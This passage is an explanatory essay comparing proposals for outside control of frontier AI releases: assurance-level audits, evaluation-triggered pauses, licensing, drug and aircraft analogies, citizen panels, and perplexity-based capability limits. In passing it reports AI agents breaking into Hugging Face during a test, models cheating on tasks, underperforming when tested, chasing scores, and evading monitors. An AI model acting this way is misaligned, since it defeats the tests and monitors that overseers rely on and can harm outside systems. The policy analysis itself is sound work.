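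The claim that outsiders should have a say has support from OpenAI's own leaders. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The obvious objection is that most people can't judge whether a safeguard will stop a skilled attacker. Specialists can, at least roughly, but they have no special right to decide how much danger other people should accept.

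A harder objection is that the people affected disagree with each other. A network administrator may want a model released to find flaws in the network, while a neighbour fears what criminals will do with it. If each affected group had a veto, any one group could keep the model from all the others. The premise therefore supports a shared decision better than a veto for every group.

Delay is a drawback of any binding check. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave society exposed. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely each of these harms is.

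### An invented example

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster, an expected loss of $500 million. The developer would gain $300 million from the release and bear 20% of any loss. The public as a whole would gain $400 million, including the developer's $300 million. The chance of disaster might instead be 0.1%.

| Expected result of release | Harm has a 1% chance | Harm has a 0.1% chance |
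|---|---|---|
| Developer | $300m − $100m = +$200m | $300m − $10m = +$290m |
| Everyone else | $100m − $400m = −$300m | $100m − $40m = +$60m |
| Total | −$100m | +$350m |

At 1%, the developer releases the model even though the release does more harm than good. With *p* as the probability of disaster, the release is worthwhile overall if

$400 million > *p* × $50 billion, or *p* < 0.8%

The developer, which counts only its own gains and losses, will release the model if

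$300 million > 0.2 × *p* × $50 billion, or *p* < 3%

A binding check can do some good when the probability is between 0.8% and 3%, because the developer wants to go ahead and shouldn't.

At a 0.1% chance of disaster, the release is worth making even for everyone other than the developer. But a veto-holder who would be blamed for a disaster and get no credit for the benefits has a reason to block the release if there is any chance of disaster. If they counted the full expected loss of $50 million but only a fraction of the $400 million in benefits, they would block the release unless that fraction exceeded 12.5%, even though the release would leave the public $350 million better off.

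Greater liability could also correct the developer's incentive. If the developer had to bear 75% of the loss, its cut-off would fall from 3% to the correct 0.8%, and nobody else would need a veto. But the developer would have to be able to pay $37.5 billion after a disaster, and courts would have to trace the harm back to its model.

The same calculation can include the cost of delay. If the $400 million arrives evenly over a year and a one-month review loses a month of it, the review costs about $33 million. For a release that will go ahead anyway, the review must cut the expected loss by about 7% to pay for itself when the probability of the loss is 1%, and by two-thirds when it is 0.1%.

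The example is simplified, because nobody can measure the chance of a disaster well enough to tell 0.7% from 0.9%. People may also reasonably want to avoid a catastrophe more strongly than its expected cost suggests, and putting a price on deaths hides who would die. The developer usually has options between releasing the model and having it blocked, such as adding a filter or starting with a few customers. Blocking a model could achieve less if a rival releases its own, and publishing the weights could make a mistake permanent.

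### What the proposals would change

The main proposals differ in whom they would trust with the decision.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits at four assurance levels | The auditor reaches a conclusion; a law or contract would have to say who acts on it | Tests, records and interviews; continuous monitoring at the top levels | The company can correct factual errors; a mediator settles disputes over access |
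| Pause triggered by an evaluation | Whoever sets the limit and scores the test | A result that crosses the limit | A retest, if the rule allows one |
| Licensing | A government agency | Mandatory tests by the agency or testers it licenses | An administrative process that still needs defining |
| Binding citizen panel | People chosen by lot | Briefings and expert testimony | Depends on the design; could be a court or a referendum |
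| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers, each for itself, unless someone adds an enforcer | How well the model predicts text, other tests, proof of safeguards | None named |

### Audits and who pays for them

Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are levels of confidence that an audit can support. Unlike Charnock and colleagues' access levels, an AAL covers the company's conduct as well as its models.

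| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and limited company information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
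| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

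Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of internal records, but it covered only one question.

The levels show how much someone with binding authority over a release would have to take on trust. A typical AAL-1 conclusion is that evaluators found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An official who approved a release on that basis would still rely on the company's word for most facts about how it trained and deployed the model. At AAL-2, the auditor could check whether the company had followed its own release procedure.

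Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Such a refusal now mostly makes a public report less informative, but it would delay the launch if the release needed the auditor's approval.

An auditor with that much power would need to be independent of the company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. It suggests a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, the lower figure would buy up to ten AAL-2 audits. An assessor who gave a harsh verdict would no longer lose a client directly, but companies could still pressure whoever runs the fund. Koivula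 and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it and assessors to rotate between companies.

### Pauses triggered by evaluations

A rule could stop a release or a training run whenever a test result crosses a limit set in advance, so that nobody has to decide each time. This would make it harder for the company to rationalize going ahead, but somebody would still have to choose the test and the limit.

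METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Under a 100-hour limit, the choice of scoring would decide whether the model passed or triggered a pause. A developer would also have a reason to aim just below the limit, and a model that noticed it was being tested might underperform.

So far, pauses have mostly followed incidents or executives' own judgement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies find it hard to dispute a break-in, but by then the harm has already happened. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and said no incident was behind the decision.

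Amodei wants Congress to mandate a different kind of pause. Anthropic already bars a new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days after training, except for safety research. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the period. The pause would start automatically, so nobody would have to prove danger first. But it would also end automatically unless the agency extended it, so the agency's power would be closer to a veto than to a power of approval.

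Some critics would go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects even a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

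### Licensing

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs permission before it can train, use or release certain models. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for this kind of approval regulation, but recommends substantial groundwork before a government applies it to frontier models. That order is sensible, because a regulator that couldn't evaluate the models would have to approve or delay them blindly.

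Amodei's five principles for legislation include mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Under his proposal, the government could block public releases, training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Covering internal use would fill a large gap, since no release gate applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions, which Anthropic had good reason to request after June.

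Congress would still have to design that process. For example, it might let the agency impose an emergency block for a few days, which would lapse unless the agency gave the developer its evidence and an independent panel confirmed the block. Mowshowitz worries that required tests and audits could fail to constrain developers, and that an unwilling company could easily game a mandatory risk report. In the near term, politics may matter more than design. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Stanton quotes a public affairs professor who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

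A licensing law also has to define which models need a licence, and the computing power used in training is becoming a poor test. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A licensing rule that applied California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to each model would therefore not cover most of them.

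### Medicines

Drug approval is the closest familiar model. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that trials show it to be safe and effective for a stated use. The FDA also consults panels of outside experts, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against the near-unanimous advice of its panel.

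The FDA shows that an approval requirement can last for decades in an industry with a lot of money at stake. Its staff also face the incentive described in the invented example, because a patient harmed by an approved drug is easier to identify than one who died waiting for a drug still under review.

The comparison with drug approval fails in several ways. A pill has the same chemical composition ten years after its trial, while a developer may change a model or its filters within days. The FDA aims to review a standard drug application in about ten months, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks apart. A drug trial also tests a certain dose on patients with a certain illness. A foundation model has no fixed use, and hostile users search for ways to make it fail. Regulators can approve software, and *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800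 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, but each device had a defined medical purpose.

A drug trial in which nobody has a certain side effect can't rule out a low rate of that harm, and neither can a set of test prompts that produces no harmful outputs. Drug regulators therefore keep monitoring medicines after approval and can remove them from sale. An AI regulator generally couldn't recall a model once its developer had published the weights, because anyone who had downloaded them could keep and copy them.

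### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

A new type of aircraft needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough engineers to check every part itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. AI regulators would face the same shortage and could easily adopt the same solution.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. Its new MCAS software could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and later investigations found that key FAA staff did not understand the full extent of the change. Pilots' manuals did not describe the system. Faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

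The FAA had full legal power to refuse the certificate, but it lacked accurate information about the aircraft. Outside testers are in the same position when a developer changes a model after they have examined it, and a stronger veto would not solve that problem.

The aftermath also suggests a benefit of having more than one authority. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash and many other countries followed, while the FAA waited another two days. If a single agency controlled AI releases and made a mistake, no other regulator might be able to correct it.

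AI lacks much of what makes aircraft certification work. Aviation regulators expect a system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups, without flying that long, but a model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Crash investigators can also recover a flight recorder, whereas a victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn that a model was involved.

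### Binding citizen panels

A citizen panel would let people chosen by lot vote on whether to release a model, after hearing and questioning experts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's experiments with public input did not bind the companies. The democracy-levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks such arrangements by how much power they give a democratic process. At the lowest level, a company decides alone. At successively higher levels, a democratic process informs the decision, makes it, and controls the rules for later decisions.

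Governments have occasionally given such panels real power. In 2004, British Columbia asked 160 citizens to consider a new voting system and promised to put any change they recommended to a referendum. They recommended one, and almost 58% of voters supported it in 2005, short of the 60% it needed. Courts give even more power to juries with no legal training, whose verdicts can send someone to prison.

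A jury applies law written by others to evidence that both sides can challenge. A panel deciding on an AI release would have neither rules to apply nor a way to challenge the evidence unless a government or company created them. The British Columbia assembly worked for most of a year, far longer than the gap between two models. A panel would therefore be more practical if it set rules in advance, such as how much risk to strangers is acceptable or who gets early access to a model that finds software flaws. Technical staff would be bound by these rules and could apply them to each release.

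Choosing members by lot doesn't guarantee a place for the people most at risk. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including no one from that group. Reserving seats would help, but somebody would have to decide which groups qualify. A national panel would also leave out people in other countries who use the model or suffer from its misuse.

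### OpenAI's capability limits and Anthropic's reply

Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30 would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, and the main condition for passing the first would be the ability to monitor the model.

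Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. It equals *e* raised to the power of the model's loss, or average prediction error. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. GPT-3.5 was therefore about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with about 2.2 for the latest models. Pachocki argues that perplexity will stay informative as other tests become too easy.

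The proposal doesn't specify a ceiling, who would enforce it or how to appeal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify the figures. A regulator could solve that problem by requiring every company to run its models on the regulator's own secret text. The companies' results would still be difficult to compare because models split text into tokens differently.

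Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored lower on Anthropic's capability index (137 against 149).

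Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase scores. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so a limit based only on loss would have registered almost none of OpenAI's progress between them. This is strong evidence against using loss alone, although Altman and Brockman had proposed using it with other evaluations.

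Kaplan would rather combine several checks: capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies, who could check whether the other measurements were made honestly.

Leaders of both companies have separately asked for an outsider to have the final decision, though neither company's measurements would give an outsider that power. Amodei wants the US government to have it. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Until such a body exists, OpenAI would judge for itself whether it could monitor a model well enough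 to pass the first threshold. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra already describes a model that could evade monitors built to catch it.
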